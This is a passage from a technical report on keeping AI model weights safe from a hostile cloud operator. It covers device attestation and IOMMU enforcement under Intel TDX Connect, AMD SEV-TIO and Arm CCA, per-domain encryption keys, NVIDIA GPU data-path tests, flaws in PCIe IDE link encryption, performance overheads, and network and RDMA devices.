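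All this evidence reaches the VM through the host, which might alter it. In TDX Connect, the TDX module hashes the device's evidence when it first receives it, and separately hashes the interface report. The VM hashes the copies it got from the host and submits the results to the module, which marks the interface as valid only if the hashes match.

Matching hashes do not show that the evidence is recent. The host can collect a device's measurements when it first connects the device, store them and give the same copy to every VM that later uses the device. Intel warns that the device may receive new firmware in the meantime. A VM that is about to handle weights should therefore request new measurements that include its own nonce. Intel's specification names the tenant as responsible for attestation, but an editor's note left in the published text reads "or is it VMM?", meaning the hypervisor.

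If the device passes the VM's checks, the VM accepts it. In Intel's design, the host has already prepared two mappings, one that lets the device reach the VM's private memory and one that lets the VM reach the device's registers. Each mapping stays "pending", and therefore inactive, until the VM accepts it. The VM then requests that the interface start, and the security manager moves the interface to the running state.

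Accepting a device can give it extensive access to the VM's memory. Intel connects an accepted device to the same page tables that the processor cores use for the VM's private memory, so the device and the cores can access the same memory. AMD lets the VM limit a device's access by supplying page tables for the device and assigning it a privilege level. In either design, a VM that holds plaintext weights should accept only devices trusted with those weights, which on the example server are the eight accelerators. The network cards and drives need only ciphertext, so the VM can leave them untrusted.

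### How the processor enforces the decision

The IOMMU has to distinguish an accepted device's requests from those of other devices. TDISP devices mark their requests with a bit called the T bit and send them over an encrypted PCI Express link. Only the device and the processor's port hold the keys to that link, so another card cannot impersonate the device by producing a valid marked request. The port decrypts and authenticates each request, then passes it to the IOMMU with the T bit intact.

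Intel gives the IOMMU two sets of tables. The hypervisor manages the ordinary set, which covers unmarked requests. Marked requests go through the second set, and only the TDX module can give the IOMMU its location. Unmarked requests cannot reach private memory, whatever the hypervisor writes in its tables.

AMD adds a check on page ownership. Its processors keep a Reverse Map Table, which records whether a page belongs to the hypervisor or to a particular VM. SEV-TIO adds a Secure Device Table, which records which VM each device interface belongs to. The Secure Processor fills in this table, and the hypervisor cannot write to it. When a device requests access to a page, the IOMMU compares the device's VM with the page's owner. It treats a device with no VM as part of the host.

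Arm has a third version in its Confidential Compute Architecture, where confidential VMs are called "Realms" and firmware called the Realm Management Monitor manages them. Arm's IOMMU, the SMMU, checks whether a page belongs to Realms in general or to ordinary software, but not which Realm it belongs to. Translation tables that the Monitor controls therefore have to keep one Realm's devices away from another Realm's pages.

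| Design | Who configures private access | Who checks each request | What the VM must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX Connect | The TDX module, at the hypervisor's request | The IOMMU, using tables reserved for marked requests | The device's evidence, the DMA mapping and the register mapping |
| AMD SEV-TIO | The AMD Secure Processor, at the VM's request | The IOMMU, comparing the device's VM with the page's owner | The device's evidence, its access to memory and the register pages |
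| Arm device assignment | The Realm Management Monitor | The SMMU, using page-ownership checks and the Monitor's tables | The device's evidence, its DMA access and the register mapping |

In all three designs, the hypervisor still handles much of the work, such as setting aside memory for tables and passing messages, but it cannot complete a device assignment without the VM's approval.

### A network card aimed at the weights

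Suppose the confidential VM on the example server has decrypted the weights into private memory and accepted only the eight accelerators. A hostile administrator controls the firmware of one network card. The administrator adds an entry to the hypervisor's IOMMU tables that directs the card to a page holding part of the weights, and the card sends a request to read it.

On an AMD processor with SEV-TIO, the request proceeds as follows:

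1. The request arrives with the card's requester ID, the number that identifies a sender on PCI Express.
2. The IOMMU looks up that number in the Secure Device Table. The card does not belong to any VM, so the IOMMU treats the request as coming from the host.
3. The IOMMU translates the address using the hypervisor's tables. This succeeds, because the administrator has added the entry.
4. The IOMMU looks up the resulting page in the Reverse Map Table, finds that it belongs to the confidential VM and refuses the request.

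On an Intel processor, the request has no T mark, so the IOMMU uses the hypervisor's tables. These tables cannot grant access to private pages, so the IOMMU blocks the read.

The administrator could try to make the card look like one of the accelerators by copying that accelerator's requester ID and setting the T bit. The card's request would fail authentication at the processor's port because the card does not have the accelerator's link keys. If the card supports TDISP, the administrator could set up its own encrypted link and ask the TDX module to map the card to the VM. That mapping would stay pending until the VM accepted it.

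The hypervisor could also try to take the page instead of the device. On AMD, it can change a page's entry in the Reverse Map Table, but this clears a "validated" bit that the hypervisor cannot set again. The VM's next attempt to use the page causes an exception, which alerts its software. The contents are still encrypted with the VM's memory key, so the card would not obtain readable weights. On Intel, the hypervisor must block a VM's pages before removing them, and the TDX module prevents this while any TDISP device is bound to the VM.

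The attack does succeed if the VM's own software has put the weights in a shared page, which the IOMMU correctly allows the card to read.

### Showing that no other device has access

A remote verifier does not observe these requests, and the accelerators' reports contain no information about the network card. A report from the card itself would identify its firmware but would not show which pages the IOMMU allows the card to read.

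The evidence for exclusion therefore has to come from the processor and the VM. The processor's report should show that the chip is genuine and runs firmware that denies devices access to private memory by default. The VM's measurements should identify software that accepts only approved devices and keeps plaintext weights out of shared pages. If both hold, an unlisted card is blocked in the same way as the network card in the example.

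The list of accepted devices is harder to verify than the default rule. A VM accepts devices after it starts, so the launch measurements cannot include them. The owner can build the list of acceptable devices into the measured software, or have that software report each device it accepts. Either way, the verifier relies on that software to work correctly. The owner should therefore prefer a small program that accepts exactly eight accelerators and then refuses all further requests.

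One objection is that this reasoning relies heavily on processor firmware that is complicated and may have bugs. For example, the IOMMU caches recent translations to save time, and an old entry could let a device reach a page after the VM had withdrawn permission. Intel's TDX module does not free a private page until the hypervisor has cleared the relevant entries. AMD requires VMs that use SEV-TIO to have a direct interface to the IOMMU, so that they can clear entries without relying on the hypervisor. Some devices also cache translations themselves, which Intel's module may block for external cards unless the platform has a suitable control.

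The objection is a good reason to require up-to-date, independently reviewed firmware. An inventory of devices would not avoid the problem, because the same firmware would have to enforce the inventory.

The processor's rule also covers only the server's main memory. While in use, the weights are in the accelerators' memory too, and a network card may be able to send requests to an accelerator through a PCI Express switch without going through the processor's IOMMU. The accelerator has to block those requests itself. The H100 register scan by Gu and colleagues supports NVIDIA's claim that its GPUs block most outside access to their registers, but it did not test whether other devices can read GPU memory. A verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the processor blocks access to the VM's memory and that each accelerator blocks access to its own.

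### Binding the device reports to the platform report

The device and platform reports must be bound together, or a hostile host could pass off a genuine report from an accelerator in another rack. TDX Connect prevents this inside the server. The TDX module conducts the SPDM session with the device and records the hash of the evidence it receives there, which a report from another rack would not match. The module also uses the session to deliver the keys for the encrypted PCI Express link, so the device that supplied the evidence is the one at the other end of the link. In AMD's design, the Secure Processor likewise authenticates the device and agrees on the link keys in one SPDM session.

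The remote verifier does not see the TDX module compare the hashes, so it needs another way to link the device evidence to the VM. The VM can provide this link by including a hash of the evidence in its own signed report. The verifier can then follow a chain from the processor to the measured software to the devices that the software accepted.

The verifier can check the device's signed measurements without trusting the VM. Intel notes that the signature also protects against some attacks inside the device. A compromised component that only manages the SPDM session could forge unsigned measurements, but it could not sign them if a separate part of the device held the key.

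The interface report is less protected once it leaves the server. It reaches the processor through the SPDM session, and the TDX module confirms to the VM that nobody has changed it. The format that Poirier and colleagues propose can include an interface report, but a remote verifier that receives one this way has to trust that the VM's software passed on the same copy it checked.

### Resets, replacements and new cards

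A VM accepts a device for a particular session. Under TDX Connect, the host must release every interface from its VM and disconnect the devices before it can retrain or reorganise the PCI Express links. After a disconnection, the processor and the device must set up a new SPDM session and new link keys, and the VM must examine the device again. The same should apply after a reset that erases the device's keys, since the device can no longer send valid marked requests.

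If a technician replaces the fifth accelerator with another card in the same slot while the server is running, the new card may receive the old one's requester ID, which could still have an entry in AMD's Secure Device Table. The processor rejects the new card's traffic because the card doesn't have the old one's link keys. The host can clear the old entry with the release procedure, which AMD designed to work even if the device has stopped responding or has been removed. The replacement then starts in the unlocked state, as does any card added to an empty slot.

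A VM can ask the host to remove a device, but a hostile host may report that the removal is finished while the device is still attached. If the VM then reuses the memory it had set aside for the device, the device may be able to read whatever the VM puts there. Intel tells VM software to confirm the interface's state with the TDX module before reusing the memory.

The host can also take a device away at any time without the VM's consent. This can stop the model from running, but TDISP requires the device to erase any private data before returning to the unlocked state. The erasure depends on the device's firmware, which is one more reason to check that firmware before accepting the device.

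A device in the error state must not expose the VM's data, but Intel leaves it to each manufacturer to decide how software finds out that an error has occurred, so the VM's driver needs to know the method for its accelerator.

The weights' owner is not automatically notified of any of these changes. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so the VM's software should either refuse replacement devices or get the owner's approval before sending them any weights.

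### What was available by late 2026

The designs were published before products supported them. In its June 2025 specification, Intel does not guarantee these interfaces in any future processor. The hypervisor on an Intel server can check whether the platform supports TDX Connect by reading a flag in the TDX module. A separate setting, fixed when the host builds a VM, turns on the associated memory rules for that VM. A processor that supports ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP therefore does not necessarily support direct access by trusted devices.

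Linux 6.19, released in early 2026, added shared code that lets a host authenticate PCI Express devices and encrypt the links to them. AMD's SEV-TIO was the first processor technology to use it. That version contained only the outline of the code for binding a device to a VM. For later versions, the version number alone is not enough to establish that a system supports binding, because the host's kernel must be able to lock and bind an interface, the VM's kernel must be able to inspect and accept it, and the accelerator's driver must work with both.

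Confidential VMs were already using accelerators by the older method. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed single-GPU assignment for Hopper, the Blackwell B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, in each case "with a Bounce Buffer". With this method, the GPU never reads the VM's private memory. This makes it simpler to establish that devices are blocked from the VM's private data in main memory, because the processor can block every device. But the VM has no TDISP interface report, and the link between the GPU's evidence and the VM depends on NVIDIA's driver and its SPDM session.

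In the second half of 2026, Google began offering a preview of confidential VMs with RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs in all its regions, according to the news summary *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026). NVIDIA has announced that Apple will use NVIDIA's confidential GPUs on Google Cloud to expand Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple's AI requests when they are too large for a phone or laptop. Customers still have to ask whether a service's GPUs use TDISP or bounce buffers, since "confidential GPU" can describe either.

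### When the tenant runs the host

NVIDIA's newest option, Confidential Bare Metal, changes who controls the host. The product page describes it as a way for AI labs and model owners to run their models on dedicated machines that they operate and verify themselves. The page gives no launch date, but a Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), dates the launch to 21 October 2026.

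According to the same report, NVIDIA's confidential computing now covers Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and two eight-GPU Rubin systems with Intel-compatible processors, among other platforms. The report lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as cloud providers supporting deployments, and adds that Google is extending its support to machines with GB300 NVL72 systems. Cohere, a developer of language models, plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in its Model Vault service. The Grace processors in the NVL72 racks use Arm cores, so neither TDX Connect nor SEV-TIO applies to them. A verifier should therefore ask what protects their main memory from other devices.

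With a confidential VM, the tenant does not trust the host's software, and the processor enforces the boundary between them. In Confidential Bare Metal, the tenant supplies the host's software. According to NVIDIA's documentation, that software and the tenant's administrators remain trusted, while the infrastructure owner is outside the trust boundary.

This simplifies access control in one respect, because there is no hostile hypervisor to add entries to the IOMMU's tables. On an ordinary bare-metal machine, the operating system fills in those tables. If Confidential Bare Metal works the same way, the tenant's operating system controls which devices can reach the weights, and no separate VM has to approve each one. The network card in the earlier example would then stay blocked only if the tenant's system configured the IOMMU correctly and nobody with administrative access changed the settings.

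A verifier would then need measurements of the whole host system, including its IOMMU settings, whereas with a confidential VM it would not need to measure the hypervisor. The verifier would also need evidence that the provider cannot alter the host system through the management controller or by replacing firmware between tenants.

Confidential Bare Metal leaves the lab's own administrators inside the trust boundary. This is acceptable to a lab that wants to keep its weights from a cloud provider, because it already trusts its administrators and gains control over the full software stack. But an auditor or regulator checking the lab cannot assume those administrators are trustworthy, and would need further controls on what they can change after the machine starts.

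## Separate encryption keys for each protected domain

Access rules determine which devices may read a VM's private memory. Encryption protects the weights in the memory modules, on the PCI Express connection and on the links among accelerators, where those rules do not apply. With per-domain encryption, each confidential VM, device session or other protected domain has its own key, so a stolen key exposes one domain rather than the whole machine.

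The weights in the example server can pass under four kinds of key, in addition to the owner's key for the weight file.

| Key | Who creates it | Location | Who can get plaintext through it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VM memory key | The processor | The processor's memory controller | The VM's software and any device the VM has accepted | No longer than the VM |
| PCI Express link keys (IDE) | The security managers in the processor and the device, over SPDM | The processor's port and the device | The processor and that device | Until the host reclaims the device |
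| Session keys between VM and accelerator | NVIDIA's driver in the VM and the GPU's control processor, over SPDM | The VM's private memory and the GPU | The VM and that GPU | Until the GPU resets |
| Keys for accelerator-to-accelerator links | Depends on the manufacturer | Depends on the manufacturer | The accelerators at each end, and the switches if they have the keys | Depends on the manufacturer |

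The server needs either IDE keys or session keys for the trip to the accelerator, depending on how it transfers data.

IDE keys are assigned per card rather than per VM. In AMD's design, the Secure Processor sets up the encrypted link before the host assigns any part of the card to a VM, and closes it only when the host reclaims the whole card. If two VMs share a card, keeping them separate relies on the card's firmware and the processor's tables, not on the link encryption. On the example server, one VM has all eight accelerators, so this matters only when the provider passes a card to its next customer.

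### What a memory key adds to access control

A separate memory key does not protect a VM's private memory from a device that the VM has accepted. When an accepted accelerator requests a page of private memory, the memory controller decrypts the page and returns plaintext, so the accelerator does not need the key. If the VM accepted a network card by mistake, the controller would decrypt pages for that card too.

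The key helps if someone reads the memory without going through the controller, for example by copying the memory modules' contents, although some physical attacks get around it. It also helps if a request reaches the controller under another domain's key. Suppose a firmware bug lets the hypervisor read one of the VM's pages. If the whole machine shared a single key, the controller would return readable weights. With a separate key for each VM, the controller would apply the hypervisor's key, or none, and return scrambled data. But if the bug made the request appear to come from the VM, the controller would apply the VM's key and return readable weights.

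On AMD and Intel processors, every confidential VM has its own memory key. Intel's TDX module assigns each VM a key number, and the memory controller uses the matching key. On Arm, giving each Realm a different key requires an optional extension called Memory Encryption Contexts. Without it, Realms on the same machine may share a key, and only the access checks separate them. The extension makes little difference on a server with one confidential VM. On a server that several customers share, a verifier should check whether the processor has the extension and whether the firmware uses it.

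### The session keys for one GPU

The driver in the VM and the GPU's control processor, the GSP, agree on a master secret during their SPDM session. They derive all the other session keys from it. On an H100, Gu and colleagues counted these keys:

- Six protect traffic with the GSP. Two are for commands and replies, two for memory transfers and two for reports of memory faults.
- Six protect traffic sent to SEC2, the GPU's security processor. They encrypt or sign data from user programs, from the operating system's drivers and from the process that erases memory.
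- Thirty-two protect bulk copies. The GPU has eight logical copy engines, and each has four keys, one for each direction of travel for user programs and the same again for drivers.

That makes 44 keys for a single GPU. They separate kinds of traffic but not programs, because all channels that use the same copy engine share its keys, though each channel has its own counters to prevent replays. Two programs in one VM could therefore send data under the same key. A verifier should treat everything inside the VM as one domain and not expect these keys to protect the weights from another program running there.

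The weights are in plaintext inside the GPU, so access rules have to protect them there. Once a compute engine has used the protected region of memory, the hardware stops that engine from accessing memory outside the region. Data can leave through a copy engine, which encrypts it on the way out. This makes it harder for a faulty program on the GPU to write readable weights to shared memory.

The keys must also be deleted before anyone else uses the GPU. SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes all the session keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible on the PCI Express bus. Gu and colleagues describe this process mainly from NVIDIA's patents and did not test whether anything survives a reset.

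### Bounce buffers and direct transfers

Both methods of moving weights from the VM to an accelerator send only ciphertext over the PCI Express connection. They differ in what encrypts the weights and in what the accelerator can access.

| Step | Bounce buffer | Direct transfer with TDISP and IDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the weights | A processor core reads them, and the memory controller decrypts them with the VM's key | The accelerator requests them, and the memory controller decrypts them with the VM's key once the IOMMU allows the request |
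| 2. Encrypt for the journey | The core encrypts them with a session key | The processor's port encrypts them with the link key |
| 3. Store in shared memory | The driver writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer | No such step |
| 4. Cross the connection | The accelerator fetches the ciphertext by DMA | The port sends the ciphertext to the accelerator |
| 5. Decrypt | A copy engine checks the data and decrypts them into protected memory | The accelerator's port checks and decrypts them, and the accelerator stores them |

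A bounce buffer requires software to encrypt each item before sharing it. Gu and colleagues point out that this makes programming harder and increases the risk of leaving something unprotected. With IDE, the hardware encrypts all traffic on the protected stream, so a programmer cannot accidentally leave any of it unencrypted.

An accelerator using a bounce buffer can read only what the VM puts there, whereas direct access lets it read other private memory. The accelerators will hold the weights anyway, so access to the weights in main memory adds little risk. But the same memory may contain the key to the weight file or the key the VM uses to sign its attestation evidence. With direct transfers, the VM should erase the file key as soon as it has decrypted the weights. On AMD processors, it can also use its own page tables to prevent the accelerator from accessing other secrets.

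In early 2026, NVIDIA's driver still supported only bounce buffers for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, according to the version 590 release notes that Gu and colleagues cite. Intel has announced hardware support for TDX Connect on its Xeon 6 processors with Performance-cores.

### Testing the data paths on an H100

Gu and colleagues traced the six paths between a confidential VM and an H100 by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed through them. They also replaced some shared libraries to observe the closed-source software indirectly.

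| Path | What the researchers did | What was protected | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Identified commands using a list of 1,588 types and inspected the shared buffer from the host | The contents of commands and replies | Message headers and queue positions, which a host could also alter |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Timed 4,394 transfers over the life of a VM | The data | A timing difference between small and large transfers |
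| GPU memory faults | Caused faults deliberately | The fault reports | A pointer that moves whenever a fault occurs |
| Unified memory, which gives the processor and GPU one set of addresses | Traced the drivers' commands and keys | The commands that manage memory, once set-up is complete | Queue data and completion signals in the set-up channel |
| Memory erasure | Traced the signed erase commands | The commands, against tampering | The commands' contents and the signals that report completion |
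| CUDA programs | Intercepted key requests and calls to an encryption library | Unknown | Unknown |

Weights normally take the CUDA path. The researchers found that, on this path, the driver obtains the copy engines' keys for user programs and the matching SEC2 keys. From this they inferred, as a "reasoned speculation", that CUDA probably encrypts weights with a copy engine's key and puts them in a shared buffer, and that the engine then decrypts them inside the GPU.

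A later study, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), provides some support. Asad and Grunseid monitored the same encryption library while a B200 GPU sent 8.25 GiB of data back to the processor, and they recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB. The two data totals are close, which suggests that the software encrypted essentially all of the bulk data. However, weights travel in the opposite direction when a model loads, and the study measured speed rather than auditing security. An auditor could usefully repeat the test in the loading direction and inspect the shared buffer from the host.

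Of the other findings, the unprotected signals for memory erasure are the most relevant to weights. A hostile host might forge a completion signal, causing the driver to treat memory as erased before the GPU has finished erasing it. The host can't change what an erase command does, because the GPU checks a signature on each one. The host also can't reach the leftover data, which would still be in the GPU's protected region. The main risk is therefore that one program in the VM could read data left behind by another.

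The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper does not include a reply. The paper notes that earlier drivers signed erase commands with a key that also had other uses, while newer ones have two keys reserved for erasure. One signs the commands, and the other is for encryption but was still unused, so the commands remained readable. Gu and colleagues do not attribute the change to their report. They recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the exposed headers and queue data, and make transfer times constant or add random delays.

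The tests covered a single GPU with driver versions 550 and 570. They do not show how a current driver behaves or what happens when eight GPUs serve one VM.

### Flaws in the standard for link encryption

IDE is meant to detect any change to the traffic on a PCI Express link. In December 2025, the industry disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification that four Intel employees had discovered (The Hacker News, 2025). Manufacturers that followed the specification correctly could therefore still have built vulnerable products.

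| Identifier | Gap in the specification | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | A missing check on the order of packets | The receiver processes reordered or old data |
| CVE-2025-9613 | Incomplete clean-up after a request times out | The receiver accepts wrong data, or a reply reaches the wrong VM or other protected domain |
| CVE-2025-9614 | Incomplete flushing or replacement of keys when a device changes hands | Writes from the previous user's session take effect in the next user's |

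To exploit the flaws, an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCI Express interface and must create particular patterns of traffic, according to a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws (*Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification*, 2025). The notice describes the impact as a loss of integrity. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) also lists possible losses of confidentiality from the second and third flaws. Intel (2025) warns that the flaws may allow information disclosure or escalation of privilege on Xeon 6 processors with TDX Connect.

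AMD scored each flaw 1.8 out of 10, and Intel also rated the severity as low. Both ratings partly reflect the high privileges an attacker would need. That is reasonable for most computers, where someone with those privileges can already do a lot of damage. But confidential computing is supposed to protect against such an attacker, so the flaws are more serious for a model owner than the ratings indicate. The attack is still difficult, and none of the three notices describes anyone using it to steal weights.

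PCI-SIG issued an erratum for the PCI Express 6.0 standard and a draft change that improves the detection of reordered packets. It plans to include the change in versions 6.5 and 7.1, and manufacturers can also apply it to systems based on version 5. The CERT Coordination Center tells users to install firmware updates from their suppliers. AMD believed its EPYC 9005 processors might be affected and promised more details, while Intel released guidance for its processors.

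A VM cannot easily check whether the fix is in place, because the flaws are below the level visible to operating systems and applications. The verifier should instead find out which firmware versions contain the fix and reject older ones. It should do this for both ends of the link, since the processor and the device each implement IDE.

The CERT notice lists NVIDIA as not affected but gives no reason. Weights that reach a GPU through bounce buffers are already encrypted with a session key, so they do not depend on IDE. The flaws will matter more as operators move to direct transfers.

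### Links between accelerators

Accelerators must send data to each other without exposing it to the switches or the wiring. Gu and colleagues outline the requirements for this on NVIDIA hardware but do not test a product that meets them. Each pair of GPUs would share keys, which for eight GPUs means 28 pairs. The sender would encrypt the data and leave it in a small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiver would copy it and decrypt it into its own protected region.

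Blackwell encrypts these links. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on speed but did not investigate who creates the keys or whether the switches have them. They report that in confidential mode, NVIDIA disables multicast, in which a switch delivers one message to several GPUs. That would make sense if each message were encrypted for a single receiver and the switch could not re-encrypt it. But there could be other reasons, so a verifier still needs NVIDIA to confirm that the switches never hold the keys.

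On four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of direct copies by 11 to 18 percent and raised the median delay for a small write from one GPU to another from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For operations in which all the GPUs combine their results, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10 percent, but their figures of 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it imply a loss of nearly 16 percent.

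### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in showing that protection adds little overhead, but their method is sound. They used one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each workload twice on the same disks and GPUs, once in a confidential VM with the GPUs in confidential mode and once with both protections off. They did not measure how long attestation and starting a confidential VM take.

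| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | Median 1.2% less throughput, at worst 6.5%, over ten combinations of prompt and answer length |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 1.7 to 2.8% less throughput |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34 to 39% less throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 4 | 1.5% less throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2.8 to 3.6% less throughput |
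| MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 8 | 14.4% less throughput |
| Training a model with 41 billion weights | 8 | 13% more time per step with 16-bit numbers, 24% with 8-bit |

Much of the slowdown comes from giving the GPU its instructions. A GPU runs many small programs, called kernels, and the processor sends an encrypted command to start each one. Starting a kernel took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In an artificial workload with about 181 kernels per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. Bundling all the kernels into a single command reduced the increase to 4 percent.

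Standard serving software also loses time when it copies each new token, a word or part of a word, back to the CPU. Normally the GPU keeps working during the copy, but with protection on, it has to wait. The modified software moves the copy to a separate thread, which removes most of the delay. Traffic among the GPUs causes much of the remaining slowdown, especially when the model reads a long prompt and writes a short answer.

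NVIDIA measured its reported loss of 1 to 7.5 percent by running Qwen3.5-397B on newer B300 GPUs with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. The loss was at least 2.0 percent when prompts and answers were 1,024 tokens each, and at most 3.6 percent when prompts were 8,192 tokens and answers were still 1,024 tokens. Asad and Grunseid tested the same model on eight B200s and recorded a loss of 8.3 percent with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, compared with NVIDIA's 1.0 percent for the same prompt length and number of requests. The comparison is not exact, because Asad and Grunseid used answers of only 256 tokens and turned off some of the software's optimisations.

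Both groups used software modified for confidential mode, so NVIDIA's figures are a fair guide for an operator who has made the same changes, but not for one running standard software. An operator who loses more than a third of a server's throughput has an incentive to turn confidential mode off. The owner should make confidential mode a condition of releasing the weights, rather than assume that the operator will leave it on because the slowdown is small.

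### Loading a 700 GB weight file

The encrypted connection between processor and GPU is much slower than the ordinary one, which matters most when the server loads a model. A model with 700 billion weights at one byte each takes up about 700 GB. A B200 GPU has 183 GB of usable memory, so the model needs at least four of them, and the example server splits it across eight.

Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB/s from processor to GPU without protection. For the protected connection, they give two figures that do not agree. One set of tests reached about 10 GB/s, while a separate comparison lists 3.5 GB/s. The loading time is the size of the file divided by the rate:

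| Transfer rate per GPU | One GPU after another | All eight at once |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s, no protection | 14 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 10 GB/s, protected | 70 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 3.5 GB/s, protected | 200 seconds | 25 seconds |

The last column assumes that each GPU receives an eighth of the file and keeps its full rate while the other seven load, which Asad and Grunseid did not test. They found that each GPU's encryption runs on about one processor core at a time. Using 16 threads for one GPU cut its rate from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s, so software should load several GPUs in parallel rather than add threads for each one. The 10 GB/s figure has more support because it appears in two separate tests, but a cautious operator could plan for the lower figure.

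These times exclude fetching the file and decrypting it in the VM. One core on the test server could encrypt or decrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s, so decrypting 700 GB would take at least 50 seconds on a single core and less on several. Even with a decrypted copy of the weights on a drive, the VM would have to encrypt them again for each GPU. Keeping that copy would therefore save only the decryption time, which is a poor reason to store the weights in plaintext.

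## Network cards and storage devices

The example server's eight network cards, one programmable network card and eight drives carry the weights without needing to read them. The confidential VM can either give such a device only ciphertext, or check its attestation evidence and admit it to the trusted computing base, which lets it handle plaintext. The VM has no such choice with accelerators, because they compute on plaintext. AMD points out that network cards and drives need no special features to carry ciphertext, as long as software at each end handles the encryption.

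| | Ciphertext only | Admitted to the trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The processor encrypts and copies all the data | The device reads private memory directly, and its own hardware can encrypt |
| What the device can learn | Sizes, timing and network addresses | Anything in the private memory it may reach |
| What a hostile device can do | Delete, delay, corrupt or replay data | The same, and leak the weights |
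| What the verifier must check | The VM's software encrypts everything and keeps the keys | The device's identity, firmware, settings and interface report, the link encryption, and who administers the device |

Encrypting in software takes processor time. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a programmable network card, carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. At the 13.9 GB/s per core that Asad and Grunseid measured, encrypting data fast enough to fill the card would occupy about four cores. Eight such cards would occupy about 29 cores, not counting the work of copying data into shared memory.

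Loading a model adds little of this overhead. The VM has to decrypt the owner's file whichever device delivers it, so a card that could handle plaintext would save almost nothing. The overhead is much higher for training, or for a model spread over several servers, because the accelerators then exchange data across the network continuously.

A network card that the VM admits to speed up the transfer of prompts and answers could also read the weights and perhaps the file key. AMD's design allows the VM to prevent this by confining the card to certain memory pages, but the verifier then has to check those limits too. A better default is to give network cards and storage devices only ciphertext.

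### Encryption that ends inside the VM

With TLS, a program inside the VM agrees on keys with a program at the other end of the connection. The network card carries the contents in encrypted form, but the addresses, timing and volume of the traffic are exposed to it. This works with any card, including one that cannot attest.

The VM's software has to encrypt data before it reaches the kernel's bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid found that the Linux kernel's bounce buffer carried disk and network traffic but never GPU traffic, which passes through separate buffers that NVIDIA's driver manages and encrypts. The kernel copies data into its bounce buffer, which is in shared memory, without encrypting it, so the host can read any weights that a program sends in plaintext to a virtual disk or over an unprotected connection.

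The remote party also needs to know where the encrypted connection ends. Cloud services often end TLS at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers, and forward readable data from there. To rule this out, the VM can generate its own TLS key and put a hash of the public key in its attestation report. The remote party then checks that the connection uses the same key. This check is needed to protect prompts and the decryption key for the weight file, but not a weight file that the owner has already encrypted. For traffic between two servers, each VM should check the other's report before sending any weights.

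### Encryption on the card

Many network cards can encrypt traffic themselves, which frees the processor for other work. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the example of PSP, an encryption protocol from Google that such cards run. NVIDIA says ConnectX-9, the network card in its Rubin generation, supports PSP and the older IPsec standard to protect traffic between GPUs.

A card that encrypts data must first receive it as plaintext. Without TDISP, the VM can pass that plaintext to the card only through shared memory, where the host can read it before the card encrypts it. The weights would leak even if the card were genuine and its encryption flawless. Encryption on the card therefore protects weights from the operator only if the VM has admitted the card and the card can read private memory.

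Admitting a card this way requires both the card and the processor to support TDISP and link encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCI Express switch between the processor and a device must let the encrypted traffic pass through. Intel's *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility* checks whether a device's SPDM, link encryption and TDISP work with Intel processors. It tests only compatibility, so a card with firmware that leaks data could still pass.

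NVIDIA's list of ConnectX-9 security features includes secure boot, firmware authentication and attestation, but not TDISP. VentureBeat describes confidential computing on the Vera Rubin NVL72 as covering processors, GPUs and the links among GPUs, and does not mention network cards. A buyer who wants the network cards inside the protected boundary should ask for explicit confirmation that they support TDISP.

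### Remote DMA into accelerator memory

Remote DMA (RDMA) lets a network card read or write memory on another server without involving that server's processor. According to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026), RDMA can transfer more than 100 gigabits per second with delays of microseconds, but it has no built-in encryption.

Access control in RDMA depends on a number called an rkey, which software creates when it opens a region of memory to remote access. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that anyone with a valid rkey and the right address can read or write the region without further authentication. If a confidential VM doesn't trust the card, these regions can only be in shared memory, so a stolen rkey exposes ciphertext. If the VM has admitted the card and opened a region of private memory, a stolen rkey exposes plaintext. A verifier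 who accepts an RDMA card therefore also has to check which regions the VM's software opens and to whom.

NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA lets network devices access GPU memory directly, without passing data through the server's main memory (NVIDIA, *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage*). Clusters use it to move data between accelerators in different servers.

GPUDirect RDMA does not work in the confidential modes that NVIDIA documented in 2025. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing on single GPUs and on Hopper's eight-GPU systems. NVIDIA (2025) also lists the feature as unsupported in its November operations guide. NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential containers also rules out direct transfers between PCI Express devices, because the Linux interface that sets up IOMMU mappings cannot yet map one device's memory for another.

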